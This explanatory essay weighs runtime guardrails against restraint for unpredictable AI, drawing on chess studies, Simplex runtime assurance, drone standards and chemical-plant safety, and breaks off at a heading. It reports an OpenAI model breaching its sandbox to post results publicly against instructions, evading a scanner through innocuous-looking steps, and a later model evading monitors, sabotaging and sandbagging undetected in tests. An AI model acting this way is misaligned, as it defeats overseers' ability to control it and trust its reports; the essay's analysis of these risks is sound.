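# Guardrails or restraint: can runtime safeguards make unpredictable AI safe enough?

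## What guardrails, restraint and unpredictability mean

A guardrail is a mechanism that checks, limits or stops an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. The term is used most often with large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Their behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and nobody can list beforehand everything they will do. Many companies now run these models as agents that call tools, edit files or send messages, and a mistake can do damage before anybody reads it. Restraint is the alternative to catching mistakes. It means not building or not deploying a system, or limiting its capability, autonomy or access, so that the hazard does not arise.

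The dispute is over whether guardrails can make an unpredictable AI system safe enough to use. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, write that making the underlying model perfectly safe is extremely difficult, so teams usually take a powerful general-purpose model and add filters to catch what goes wrong. Defenders of this approach think it can be enough. Opponents answer that guardrails can fail, be too lax or disappear, so nobody should build or deploy such systems, except perhaps in limited forms. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, calls the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it treats the system as a given, like an alien spaceship that has just landed. He thinks the job should be to build systems that are safe by construction. Some of this disagreement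 is about the meaning of words, especially "unpredictable".

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People sometimes call a model unpredictable only because its outputs vary. A chatbot asked the same question twice may give two answers, because the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the program picks one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the program always take the likeliest continuation, which should remove the randomness, but in practice some variation remains. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, gave different outputs on exact repeats roughly a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces much of this to rounding. On a computer (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to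 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1, so the order of additions matters. Servers process requests in batches, and that order can change with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Engineers can prevent this variation by keeping the order constant, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same question may still give a terrible answer to a question nobody has tried.

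In the more serious sense, unpredictability means that nobody knows how the system will behave in situations unlike those in its training or tests. Chess is a good way to measure this because its rules leave no doubt about what counts as an error. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT models made the fewest illegal moves in familiar kinds of position. In unfamiliar kinds, at least 70% of the moves made by every GPT model in the study were illegal. Tests on ordinary games alone would have given little indication of this error rate.

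*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a way to put a number on this. Choose a quality that matters, such as safety or correctness, and a family of forecasting methods with a fixed budget of data and computing power. The system's unpredictability is then the smallest expected error that any method in the family achieves:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is what happens, S is a penalty for the gap between them, and the minimum is taken over all the forecasting methods allowed. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7. With a squared penalty, the expected error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no forecasting method can reduce. Other uncertainty comes from the forecaster's methods and shrinks as they improve. The same work describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that all perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. One car's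 failures closely follow how winding the road is, so an owner could keep it to straight roads, while two of the others show no simple pattern. Predictability is useful because it shows where a system can safely operate, but it does not make the system safe, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable on this measure.

The last meaning concerns systems more capable than the person watching them. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did, so its programmers, who were weaker players, could not predict them all. They still knew that it would try to win. The essay compares Deep Blue with an imaginary RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer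 is equally unsure of each machine's next move but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a good move that the observer missed if Deep Blue makes it. Being unable to predict an AI system's actions may not matter much if its goal is harmless. If the goal is harmful or unknown, whoever lists the actions a guardrail should block has the same trouble as the weaker chess player in predicting what the system will do.

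### Limits on moves that nobody can foresee

We can know something about all of a system's actions without being able to predict each one. Lc0, a strong chess program, appeared in the same chess study as the GPT models and played no illegal move in any position. Most people would have struggled to guess its next move, but they could have predicted that it would be legal, because ordinary code in such programs generates the legal moves and the learned part only chooses among them. A language model has to learn from examples which moves are legal.

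*ChessArena* (2025) tested an intermediate case by comparing language models with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt. With the list, illegal moves fell from 8.7% to 0.3% for one general model, Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, and from 30.7% to 0.2% for a small model tuned for chess. Some illegal moves remained because a list in the prompt doesn't prevent the model from choosing other moves.

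Researchers call the general form of the stricter arrangement a shield. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a pre-shield as a function that takes the history and the current observation and returns a set of allowed actions, from which the agent must choose. A post-shield lets the agent choose and then filters the choice. Either kind can prevent actions outside the allowed set, however the agent works internally.

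This helps with safety only if a program can check the limit and the limit covers the place where the harm would happen. Writing a limit that a program can check is easy for the rules of chess and very hard for "do no harm". *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) offers a proof that no algorithmic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. On the second condition, *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The entry also cautions that every game and every computer sits inside the real world, so a noughts-and-crosses program able to turn its circuits into a radio would have options outside the rules of the game. Such an escape is far-fetched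 for a chess program but less so for an agent with a network connection.

### What the main guardrails act on

| Guardrail | What it acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's request | Blocks it before the model answers |
| Output filter | The model's answer or proposed action | Holds it back from the user or the tool |
| Monitor | Actions or written reasoning during a run | Raises an alert or blocks |
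| Permissions | Tools, files and data | Refuse whatever the rules do not allow |
| Isolated test environment (sandbox) | The surroundings of the running system | Keeps effects inside a closed-off computer |
| Human approval | A single proposed action | Lets a person accept or refuse it |
| Shutdown | The whole running system | Stops it |

Authors use the word "guardrails" differently. Burt and colleagues, who sell AI governance services, mean only filters: lists of forbidden words, abuse detectors and restrictions on certain questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the word to any mechanism that verifies an AI's outputs before they affect the real world. The table uses a still broader definition, and the items in it have quite different weaknesses.

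Filters check text. *Faramesh* (2026) points out that once a harmful output passes the filter, nothing else prevents its execution, and that logs and alerts take effect only once execution has begun or finished. Permissions are firmer, since an agent without access to email cannot send any. But a permission system checks each action separately. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. The agent could use these two permissions to leak the data, and the permission system could not tell the leak from ordinary work.

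How well human approval works depends on how often it is required. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules permit low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Too many requests cause "approval fatigue", where the person approves them without reading, while too few let irreversible actions through without review. The worked example in *AGENTSAFE* (2025) is a medical diagnostic agent that can reach only a fixed list of medical databases and sends any suggested treatment changes to a clinician. Combining safeguards like this is normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that individual techniques have flaws and that layering them gives much stronger protection.

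Every control in the table is extrinsic, meaning that it sits outside the model and works on what can be observed. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which is an intrinsic control, and many people call that a guardrail too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for advanced AI, describes adding guardrails to a model after its main training or at deployment. Its example is a training method that, according to OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly working against its developers' wishes) from over 10% to under 1%. The term makes sense for refusal, which happens at runtime and leaves the dangerous ability in place, as a guardrail leaves the drop in place. Even training meant to erase an ability mostly suppresses it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and determined users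 can bring it back. Unlike an extrinsic control, refusal is behaviour the model has learned, so it may hold in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones, much as the GPT models' ability to follow the rules of chess did.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers ranked protective measures long before language models existed. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, lists five levels in order of preference. Elimination removes the hazard, such as by no longer using a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces it with something safer. Engineering controls place a barrier or ventilator between the hazard and the worker. Administrative controls change how people work, through training or shorter shifts. Protective equipment, such as a respirator, comes last. Measures rank higher when they depend less on what people do. Removing a chemical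 prevents all exposure to it, whereas a respirator protects only a worker who wears it correctly every time. Among barriers, NIOSH prefers those that users cannot modify and that do not interfere with the work.

The international standard for product safety reduces this to three steps: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* repeats the standard's reasoning that protection built into a product's characteristics is likely to keep working, while even well-designed guards can fail or be violated and people may ignore instructions. In this ranking, restraint belongs at the top, most guardrails in the middle, and human approval near the bottom.

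John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York have adapted the ranking to AI. They would put verifiable engineered controls first and add weaker mechanisms, such as human monitoring, where those controls are not capable enough alone, according to the university's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (CfAA is its Centre for Assuring Autonomy). They think that enough layers could let people have the benefits of the most advanced models and still contain the risks, provided the layers do not themselves rely on such models. A language model that monitors another language model would not meet this condition. Layers also do not help much if one cause can defeat several of them together.

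Their complaint about the word "guardrail" follows from this. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces the group's paper on the subject, suggests that the concept may be over-simplistic and that safety engineering can supply more specific and detailed strategies. The word covers a permission that the system cannot exceed, a filter that usually works and a prompt asking the model to behave, which belong at different levels of the hierarchy. dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) recounts the same argument among staff at a digital agency. Those against the word said that a road barrier is fairly predictable and shows its damage when it fails, while an AI guardrail may fail with a probability nobody knows, so the name gives clients a false sense of security. Those in favour replied that real barriers also corrode and that people climb over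 them. Both points seem right, and the second is a reason to ask what load an AI guardrail can take and who inspects it, as one would with a road barrier.

### Degrees of restraint

Restraint comes in degrees, and very few people favor the most extreme form. In a mild form, a company deploys a system but withholds one permission, such as letting an agent sort email without giving it the means to send any. This is similar to a guardrail, but a guardrail is a rule that blocks the agent from using a mail program it is connected to, and that rule can fail. Under restraint, the company never connects the mail program, so safety doesn't depend on such a rule. A company can also limit autonomy, by having the agent draft emails for a person to send, or limit the conditions of use, by operating a self-driving car only in weather where its safety is predictable.

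Stronger measures change the model itself or limit who can use it. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likens to inherently safe design. Early evidence cited in the paper suggests that filtering works for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also offer a model only through their own servers, release it in stages, halt a release or recall a model already on the market. A model withheld from the public may still be in use, because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

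Further along, developers decline to build one kind of system and build another instead. Russell proposes "formal oracles", whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a proof, so they cannot lie. He would also require developers to prove before deployment that a system will not cross red lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. An off switch would remain as a backup. Whole classes of current systems would have to wait, possibly for a long time. What he calls the Dune option goes further and leaves people with no computers at all. He mentions it as the alternative if provably beneficial AI cannot be achieved.

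### Failure, insufficient stringency and removal

Harm can get past a guardrail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A guardrail fails when it does not stop something it was meant to stop. For example, a car may break through a motorway barrier that has rusted through, or an AI filter meant to block instructions for making weapons may miss a request because the user has reworded it.

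Insufficient stringency means that a guardrail works as designed but still permits something harmful, because someone set its threshold or scope too loosely. It is like a sound balcony rail with a gap beneath it wide enough for a child to duck through. Burt and colleagues give examples in which a system offers plausible but wrong medical guidance, or treats a protected group unfairly, without using any word that the filter forbids.

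Removal means that someone switches the guardrail off, bypasses it through configuration, strips it out or alters it, by accident or on purpose. For example, a cook might take the battery out of a smoke alarm because toast keeps setting it off. The coding agent Claude Code has a range of permission settings, and the loosest has no approval gates.

These categories sometimes overlap. A reviewer who approves everything unread is a case of failure, since the reviewer was there to stop bad actions, but after a few months the effect is almost the same as removal. Telling failure from insufficient stringency requires knowing what the guardrail was supposed to stop, which many designers have not written down. When a filter lets an agent delete a company's live database, it has failed if its designers meant it to catch deletions, and was too lax if they never considered them.

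## The case for accepting unpredictable AI behind guardrails

People who would use unpredictable AI behind guardrails mostly accept that guardrails sometimes fail. They argue that we already live fairly safely with many things we cannot predict, because we limit what those things can do and monitor them. They also think an AI system is useful partly because it does things nobody expected, and that engineers improve guardrails mainly by using them. They can point to runtime assurance, an established engineering method that lets a simple, verified program overrule a complicated one that engineers cannot verify.

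### Living with what we cannot predict

After major surgery, a patient can often press a button to get morphine from a pump. Too much morphine can kill, and nobody can guarantee that a person in severe pain will press the button sensibly. Such pumps therefore limit the dose they will give in a set period, however often the patient presses. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Lui Sha, 2008) treats the patient as a component that nobody can verify, inside a system that must still be safe.

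Some fighter aircraft have a similar safeguard for their pilots, a computer that tracks the aircraft's position relative to the ground and takes over if a crash is imminent. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the human pilot as a "black-box complex function" and notes that a neural network could take the pilot's place in the same design. Doctors have also used drugs without fully understanding them. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, relying instead on experience with doses and side effects.

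Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, disputes the view of some AI researchers that nobody can guarantee a system's safety without understanding its internal workings. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that we already keep corporations and large computer programs in line without complete understanding, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts.

These examples are a good answer to anyone who says that we should never use what we cannot predict. They are weaker evidence about how safe a particular AI system is, because we know more about how patients, pilots and companies go wrong than about how AI does. Barak concedes that people gained this experience over thousands of years, and that AI has a different mix of skills and changes much faster. A reckless pilot also endangers only one aircraft, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share the same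 fault.

### Why unpredictability is part of the value

A user who could predict an AI's every answer would have no reason to ask it anything. Deep Blue, for example, would have been of little use to its programmers if they could have foreseen every move it made.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more recent example, an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI also tried it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. There, the model devised a new schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training, which other contestants soon used in record-setting entries. Nobody could have predicted these results in detail without doing the work themselves.

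The contest also shows a problem with the argument. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI attributes both the usefulness and the risk to the model's persistence.

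So the argument from value needs narrowing. OpenAI wanted to be surprised by the training method but not by where the results went. A user can want new ideas from a system and still want firm limits on its actions, much as a chess player wants surprising moves that are legal. Guardrails are an attempt to get surprising ideas without surprising actions. How well they work depends on whether the limits hold against a system that is good at finding ways to reach a goal.

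### Learning by use

People can't study a system's failures unless someone runs it. This is the basis of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems in stages and learning from what happens. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists this approach under the principle of "embracing uncertainty" and says the company treats safety as a science instead of relying on theory alone.

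Aviation is the usual precedent. According to Barak, about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, and deaths per passenger-kilometre fell by a factor of roughly a hundred over 50 years, halving every seven or eight years. Engineers could hardly have achieved this without aircraft in service. But Barak mentions aviation mainly as a caution. He expects AI to change too fast to allow 50 years of gradual improvement, and points out that general-purpose AI has no single outcome to count, as airlines do with safe landings.

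OpenAI's handling of its long-running model is a more direct example of the process. During limited, monitored use inside the company, OpenAI saw failures that its tests had missed. In one case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked the attempt, and the model got around it through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads a whole run and can pause it. It then restored limited access.

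To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It found that the new safeguards caught considerably more, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. When it published the account in July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no further serious circumvention.

This is reasonable evidence that use can reveal faults that testing does not, but weaker evidence that the repaired guardrails are good enough. OpenAI gave no catch rates and graded the severity of the misses itself, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. The monitor did not stop this command, which timed out before it ran.

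The lesson also came from a trial that OpenAI could stop. Few people had access, and a public posting was about the worst result. Learning by use works only if failures are visible and small enough to survive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, objects on this ground. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance of human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to where the company places the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the company's account of its approach biases it towards releasing models unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

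Barak also argues for monitoring systems in use because a monitor can be stricter than a filter. Suppose 90% of the people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons. Refusing everybody makes the product worse for them. Quietly flagging the question takes only investigators' time, so a company can flag many more questions than it could refuse. A malicious user also has to avoid detection on every query, but has to get past a refusal only once. Monitoring works if investigators can act before the user does, and Barak acknowledges that it reduces privacy.

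### Runtime assurance

Since the 1990s, engineers have been developing runtime assurance, a way to use a component without trusting it. Sha and his colleagues called their version the Simplex architecture.

Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting program, BubbleSort, with a proof that it works, and a much faster program with no proof. The fast program runs first. A verified wrapper lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, and a timer limits how long it can take. If it finishes in time, a checker goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If the answer is late or wrong, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes only 999 comparisons, while BubbleSort may need 499,500. The final list is always in order, even if a different program or a person replaces the fast program.

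Flying is harder, because a computer often cannot tell whether a command is correct. Simplex asks an easier question, which is whether the aircraft would still be recoverable afterwards. Let x be the aircraft's present state, such as its height, speed and attitude, and let u be the command that the complex controller proposes. Let f(x, u) be the state that would follow, and R the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft safe. The rule is then:

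carry out u if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise give control to the simple controller

If the aircraft starts in R, every command that the rule accepts leaves it in R. If the rule rejects a command, the simple controller takes over from a state it can handle. The aircraft therefore stays recoverable whatever the complex controller proposes. The complex controller's inner workings don't matter, so it could be a neural network. The argument depends on the sensors giving x correctly and the engineers being able to predict f well enough.

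Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is complex software that Boeing wrote for the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

ASTM, a standards organisation, has turned the idea into a practice for drones, known as F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) divides the work as follows:

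1. An input manager checks the sensor data and passes on what the other trusted parts can rely on.
2. The "complex function", which may use machine learning, proposes what the aircraft should do.
3. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and compares what it finds with limits that the designers have set.
4. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor tells a switch to take its commands from a recovery function, which might land the aircraft or return it to level flight.
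5. The monitor can give control back when the danger has passed.

Designers must supply evidence that every part except the complex function works. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted parts need the level of assurance that the complex function's job would otherwise require. In return, designers can hope to upgrade the complex function later without repeating much of the certification.

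The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, because responding takes time. The 2017 edition of the practice counts the delays in processing sensor data, deciding and starting the recovery, plus the time the recovery takes. For example, if a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, with delays of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds and a turn that takes 2 seconds, it could cover up to 50 metres in those 2.5 seconds. A cautious designer would therefore trigger the turn at least 50 metres from the edge.

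The standard also restricts where the aircraft may fly. Nagarajan and colleagues require a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe at every point in the complex function's operating range. If either is missing at some point, the designers must develop it or forbid operation there, so the method includes restraint wherever the guardrails are incomplete.

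### The drone that cannot stall

John McDermid's group at York, which has doubts about the word "guardrail", gives an example in which this approach works well. An AI planner that nobody can verify flies a drone. One danger is a stall, in which the wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The drone measures its speed and this angle, called the angle of attack, and a simple program limits any command that would cause a stall.

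Suppose the wing stalls at an angle of attack of 15 degrees and the designers set the limit at 12. If the planner commands 8 degrees, the clipper passes the command on unchanged. If it commands 18, the clipper reduces it to 12. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at half the speed the same angle gives a quarter of the lift, and a planner programmed to hold altitude would keep raising the nose as the drone slowed. The clipper limits the angle before the wing stalls, however the planner arrived at the command. Certification can then rest on the sensors, the clipper and the limit, which engineers know how to test, rather than on the planner.

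Similar designs now put language models in control. SAIF Autonomy's *Safe Experimentation With LLM Controlled UAVs* (2025) describes a language model flying a drone through a narrow air corridor while a runtime assurance module made many small corrections to keep it inside. The module succeeded, but the model may not have performed well, since the 2017 edition of ASTM's practice suggests that repeated interventions in one flight can mean the complex function is not performing properly.

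The clipper's guarantee covers only stalling, so a drone can still fly into a house. Designers must anticipate each other danger and add a monitor for it. Any danger they overlook is a case of insufficient stringency, however well the clipper works.

Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) call Simplex an emerging method for bringing AI into safety-critical systems such as aircraft. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) find "compelling evidence" that runtime assurance works well in aviation, but they are less sure that it will work for AI. Civil aviation grades components by the rigour of their development, from level A, the strictest, to level E. Where the runtime assurance parts must reach level A, current processes require the AI function to reach at least level C. The monitor must also correctly detect every failure of the AI function under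 all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the monitor could keep AI failures from disabling it, but they find it unclear whether anybody can meet the other two requirements.

Their doubts are strongest where the AI function handles perception. If a neural network identifies obstacles from camera images, a monitor can detect the network's errors only by determining what is really there, which is the problem the network was supposed to solve. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs also use machine learning. Fenn and colleagues warn that if the switching decision becomes complex enough, verifying the safeguard may be at least as hard as verifying the AI. The stall clipper avoids this problem because conventional instruments can measure speed and angle.

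### Four conditions, and where they hold

The drone example works because it meets four conditions. Engineers can define a safe region, here a range of speeds and angles. They can observe the system's state well enough to know where it is in that region. There is time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. And the system has a safe fallback, something it can do instead that causes no harm of its own. The table compares the drone with three other uses of AI.

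| Condition | Drone near a stall | Chatbot | Coding agent | Medical adviser in sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definable safe region | Yes | Rarely | For access to files and networks, but not for the purpose of the code | For some doses only |
| Observable state | Yes | The text, but not what the user will do with it | Commands, but not all their effects | Partly, and often late |
| Time to act | Yes, if the limit allows for delays | Yes, if the filter holds back the answer | Yes, if the guardrail holds back the command | Often not |
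| Safe fallback | Yes | Usually | Usually | No obvious one |

A chatbot does surprisingly well on this test. Its operator can hold each answer until a filter has checked it, and a refusal usually does little harm, though it might if someone needs urgent help. But the safe region is hard to define, because the same explanation of how a poison works may help a nurse and a murderer equally. Engineers can measure how often a filter makes mistakes, but they have no equivalent of the stall angle to build it around.

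Coding agents are a mixed case for guardrails. A program can check that an agent never writes outside a given folder, but it is far harder to check that the agent never adds a hidden security flaw. An agent's purpose is also hard to see from one command at a time, which is why OpenAI started to monitor whole runs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This may be quick enough to interrupt an agent that is slowly probing its sandbox, but it would be far too slow for one that is about to delete a database. In that case, the guardrail has to hold the command before it runs. Stopping an agent that is working on a copy of the code loses little, but stopping one halfway through changing a live system may leave the system broken.

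York's example of a hard case is an AI that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A wrong recommendation may injure the patient before any measurement shows a problem, so a monitor that waits for bad readings is too late. A maximum dose would prevent some errors, but a dose within the limit may still be wrong for this patient, and so may the decision to give nothing. The main difference from the morphine pump is that withholding treatment for sepsis can kill, whereas a pump that refuses another dose leaves the patient in pain but alive. Doctors can review the AI's advice before acting on it, which helps if they have the time and knowledge to disagree. But safety then depends on the doctor's judgement instead of the simple verified checker that made runtime assurance attractive.

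These differences suggest that "behind guardrails" means something much stronger for the drone than for the medical adviser. Guards with mathematical guarantees might make other systems safe in the same way as the drone, but only where somebody can state what the guard should guarantee.

### What OpenAI says it relies on

OpenAI sells general-purpose agents that do not meet the four conditions, so it has as much reason as any company to defend guardrails. But it does not claim that guardrails alone make these agents safe. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. Alignment here is an intrinsic control: training the model to act as its developers intend. The overview describes monitoring as "an additional layer of protection" for whatever training does not prevent.

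The company has added this monitoring to all outside use of Astra where the model can use tools, which it says takes significant computing resources. It has also isolated the models more strictly inside the company, and a new model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

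OpenAI also uses restraint. In August 2026 it said that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. So the company seems to put alignment first, add layers of safeguards, and pause training when those safeguards fall behind, rather than trust guardrails alone.

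OpenAI's arrangement differs from Simplex, although both have an AI system and something watching it. In Simplex, safety depends on the simple checker and not on the complex controller. OpenAI relies mostly on the complex system's own training, which nobody can yet verify, and uses monitors as a backup. That may be the best choice available for a general agent, because nobody can define a safe region for everything it might do. But because of this difference, the safety records of the drone and the 777 are not good evidence that such an agent is safe.

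Improving the AI also affects the two designs differently. Under Simplex, engineers can replace the complex controller with a more capable one and the safety argument still holds, as long as the checker and the fallback are sound. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. It is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected, and it could also deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They still show that a more capable model can weaken monitoring, which is there in case the model's training has failed.

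## The case for restraint

Supporters of restraint hold that it is safer to remove a hazard than to guard against it. Some also argue that nobody will ever predict very capable AI well enough to design reliable guards for it. Supporters' proposals range from ruling out one kind of agent or weapon to stopping anyone from building AI that surpasses people at almost everything.

### What you don't have can't leak

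The idea of removing hazards has a long history in chemical engineering. Trevor Kletz of the British company ICI gave it a slogan in a 1977 lecture: "What you don't have, can't leak." His *Inherently Safer Plants* dates systematic study of the subject to a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, in England. The plant converted only a little of its cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, on each pass and had to recycle most of it, so it held a large amount, hot and under pressure. When cyclohexane leaked, it formed a vapour cloud that exploded.

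Ten years later, a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India. The plant made this chemical only to turn it into something else, and storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*.

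Kletz compares three protections against fire. A water spray has to come on, and its valves may fail to open. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it may fall off, or workers may remove it for maintenance and not put it back. A material that doesn't burn needs neither spray nor insulation. He also describes water companies that use carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid to control the acidity of drinking water. Too much acid would be dangerous, but excess carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve. Dennis Hendershot, an engineer writing in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012), calls a safety feature inherent when nobody can defeat it without changing the process.

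A guard, by contrast, has to work every time. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests and its misses are independent of one another. The chance that it stops all of 1,000 such requests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. More layers would help, but Ellis notes in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* that accidents in process plants normally involve the failure of several barriers.

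The same principle might apply to an AI chatbot for a shop. The general-purpose model behind it may contain a lot of information about toxic chemicals that the shop doesn't need, just as the Bhopal plant didn't need a full tank. A model without this information can't reveal it, no matter how many customers ask or whether the filter is on.

The comparison has limits. CEP gives the example of petrol, which is both useful and hazardous because it burns. Skill at finding software flaws likewise helps both defenders and attackers. A safer substitute may also work less well. Kletz notes that using silica gel instead of carbon to purify helium removes the risk of an explosion but is less efficient. He could promise chemical companies some savings, because smaller stocks need smaller equipment. But an AI developer who holds back a capability usually gives up sales, which makes restraint harder to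 sustain against competitors.

### Can people predict something smarter than themselves?

A designer of guardrails might accept all this and still hope that better science will let people predict AI well enough to guard against it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks this is impossible for AI that is smarter than people. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof by contradiction:

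1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "its decisions" means every decision the system makes. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster. Programmers can also find out what a system will do by running a copy of it on the same input. They don't need to be as clever as the system, but they do need to know the input beforehand.

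The essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives the proof a firmer basis. An agent needs a good model of a complicated world to act well in it, and a more intelligent agent has a better model. Anyone predicting its actions has to work out which actions follow from that better model, using a worse one. By this argument, prediction should get steadily harder as systems improve, starting long before they surpass people at everything.

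Neither version rules out the kind of knowledge a guardrail needs. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions about such a system and can typically predict its overall behaviour without knowing the steps. The drone's stall clipper, for instance, works without any forecast of the planner's commands. Some limits should hold for an agent of any intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people understand the relevant chemistry so well. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that safer AI is still worth pursuing.

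Limits are much less certain where human knowledge is incomplete. The same discussion in Arbital gives the example of human psychology, which is complicated and has often surprised people with new ways to exploit it. It adds that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. If this is right, a smarter system threatens human approval more than most other guardrails, because it may find a way nobody has imagined to persuade the reviewer. Physical limits are the safest. Computer security is probably somewhere in between, because people wrote the rules but keep finding flaws in them.

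### Predicting outcomes instead of actions

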